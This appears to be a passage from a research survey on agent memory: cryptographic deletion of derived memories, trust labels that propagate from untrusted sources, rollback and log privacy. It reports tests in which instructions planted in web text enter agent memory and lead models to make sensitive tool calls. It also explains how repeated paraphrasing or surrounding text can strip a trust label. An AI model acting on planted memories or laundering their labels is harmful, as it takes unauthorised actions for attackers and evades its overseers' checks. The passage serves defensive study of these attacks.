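The hard part is deciding which sources influenced a new memory. Ameur and colleagues compared two rules. The first counts everything in the model's context as a source. The second counts only the three items closest in meaning to the new memory, so it can miss a source that the model has paraphrased or merged into a longer summary.

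They combined these rules with encryption in a system called Linera. Each memory has its own key, which the system computes from the keys of its sources:

key of summary = H(key of message 1, key of message 2, …, summary's own secret)

Nobody can compute the function H without all its inputs. When Alice asks the agent to forget a message, the system destroys its ability to compute that message's key. Every memory derived from the message then becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups, without the system having to find them.

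The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had Qwen2.5-7B write the memories, and asked for the secrets to be forgotten. They then played an attacker with every file and all the current keys:

- Ordinary deletion left 70 secrets at least partly recoverable.
- A separate key for each item left 67, because the model's own summaries and facts were still readable.
- Linera with the closest three sources left the topic of 13 secrets.
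- Linera with the whole context left none.

Counting the whole context works even after a paraphrase because it ignores the wording. The price is that the agent also loses memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If f messages lie behind a memory and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about:

(1 − p)^f

A memory derived from 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving when 1% of messages are deleted. In the test, where the agent summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. The agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100.

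Ameur and colleagues found two ways to reduce this loss. Having the model rewrite the affected memories from the surviving messages brought the score back to 27.9 but required more model calls. Writing each memory from only four messages, without earlier summaries, cut the loss from 73.0% to 3.8%.

Linera can't remove what the model's weights contain, what Alice said in another message, or what someone copied out of the system earlier. The stored graph still shows that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it.

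*LMLineage* (2026) traces sources in finer detail by assigning each source a share of each sentence. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. In a demonstration, it traced a destructive command to poisoned web text. This would be useful to an overseer in an investigation, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the shares are right.

### Labels that follow untrusted text

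Tracing can also stop a bad memory before it causes harm. An attacker's instruction in a web page can enter an agent's memory, as in the tests of planted memories, and later summaries of it may look like the agent's own work. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a trust label to each memory and passes the label on to anything the agent derives from that memory.

The harness signs each entry to show who wrote it, and links it to the entries that were in the model's context. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. The new entry gets its label by this rule:

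label = the least trusted label among sources with a weight above τ

The operator chooses the threshold τ. If a sensitive tool call, such as sending money, relies on a memory with an untrusted source, the harness can refuse the call or ask the user. The agent can still use that memory to answer questions.

In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures failed when the agent wrote the harmful summary, because the signature was genuine. Ouyang and Hou also had real models summarise an outside document in one session and act on the summary in the next. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex made the sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, no sensitive call went through in any trial. These samples are small, but the results agree with the scripted tests.

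The checks take less than a millisecond. If another model estimates the weights, each new memory also needs an extra model call. The checks can also block useful work, and how much they block depends on how precise the labels are. Blocking every sensitive action would have stopped all 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text. Checking the source of each detail, such as whether the payee came from a trusted bill, allowed 9 of them to go ahead safely.

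Repeated paraphrasing can remove the label. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that became less sure of the link each time the agent rewrote the text:

weight at step k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

Over five rewrites, the weight falls to 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite. No source is then above the threshold, so MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. The researchers chose these numbers, so real labels could fade faster or more slowly. An attacker could also lower the weight by surrounding the instruction with trusted text.

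Giving every source in the context a weight of 1 prevents this fading, but an agent that reads the web all day could end up with most of its memory labelled untrusted. The operator could use this strict rule for actions such as payments and a looser one elsewhere. Under either rule, the harness has to record the source of each memory. If the agent writes a memory with no recorded source, MemLineage treats it as trusted by default. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such memories, but it also blocks some genuine reminders from the user.

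### Versions and rollback

An operator can also restore the whole memory to an earlier version, as Letta's Git history allows. Suppose the mail assistant stores false bank details on 3 March and the operator finds out on 20 March. Restoring the version from 2 March removes the false details from that store, along with everything the agent derived from them there, including paraphrases, because that version predates them all.

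The restore also removes 17 days of good memories, and it could bring back something a user asked the agent to delete on 10 March, so the operator has to reapply later deletions and corrections before the agent starts work again. With a reliable record of sources, she could remove only the affected memories. If the false details are also in an old email, the agent could read them there and store them again.

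Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo a payment the agent has made. Ding and colleagues describe systems that pair each step of a task with an action that reverses it, such as cancelling a booking. This works only if someone has defined the reversing action and it can still be carried out.

A rollback can cause new harm. After restarting from a saved checkpoint, an agent may write a slightly different version of a payment request it has already sent, and the payment system may treat it as a new request. Ding and colleagues report that the harness can prevent this by recording the result of each irreversible action and reusing that record after the restart. The agent then learns that the payment went through without sending the request again.

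### Complete logs and private information

Tracing, testing and rollback work best with complete logs, but complete logs contain more private information. Suppose Alice gives her door code at step 10 of a 300-step task, and the harness saves the full prompt at each step. About 290 saved prompts may then contain the code. Deleting them protects Alice but also removes the records an overseer would need to replay those steps.

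Users may not know what there is to delete. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. They also note that ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps, so a user who deletes one may leave information in another.

An unchangeable log protects against someone secretly removing evidence. MemLineage keeps the original log entry after a deletion and adds a signed record of what was deleted and why. The log stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, not its text, so an operator could erase the text and still prove that the entry existed, but could not use the fingerprint to find out what it said.

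Encrypting the logs with Linera's method would make deletion apply to them too. But a full prompt depends on every message in it, so deleting one message would make the whole prompt unreadable. It is more practical to store each message once and have the saved prompts refer to it. The operator can then erase Alice's message in one place and keep the rest of each prompt, but still has to trace any summaries that repeat the code. The operator also can't exactly replay the steps whose prompts included the message, so any investigation that needs it has to happen before the deletion.
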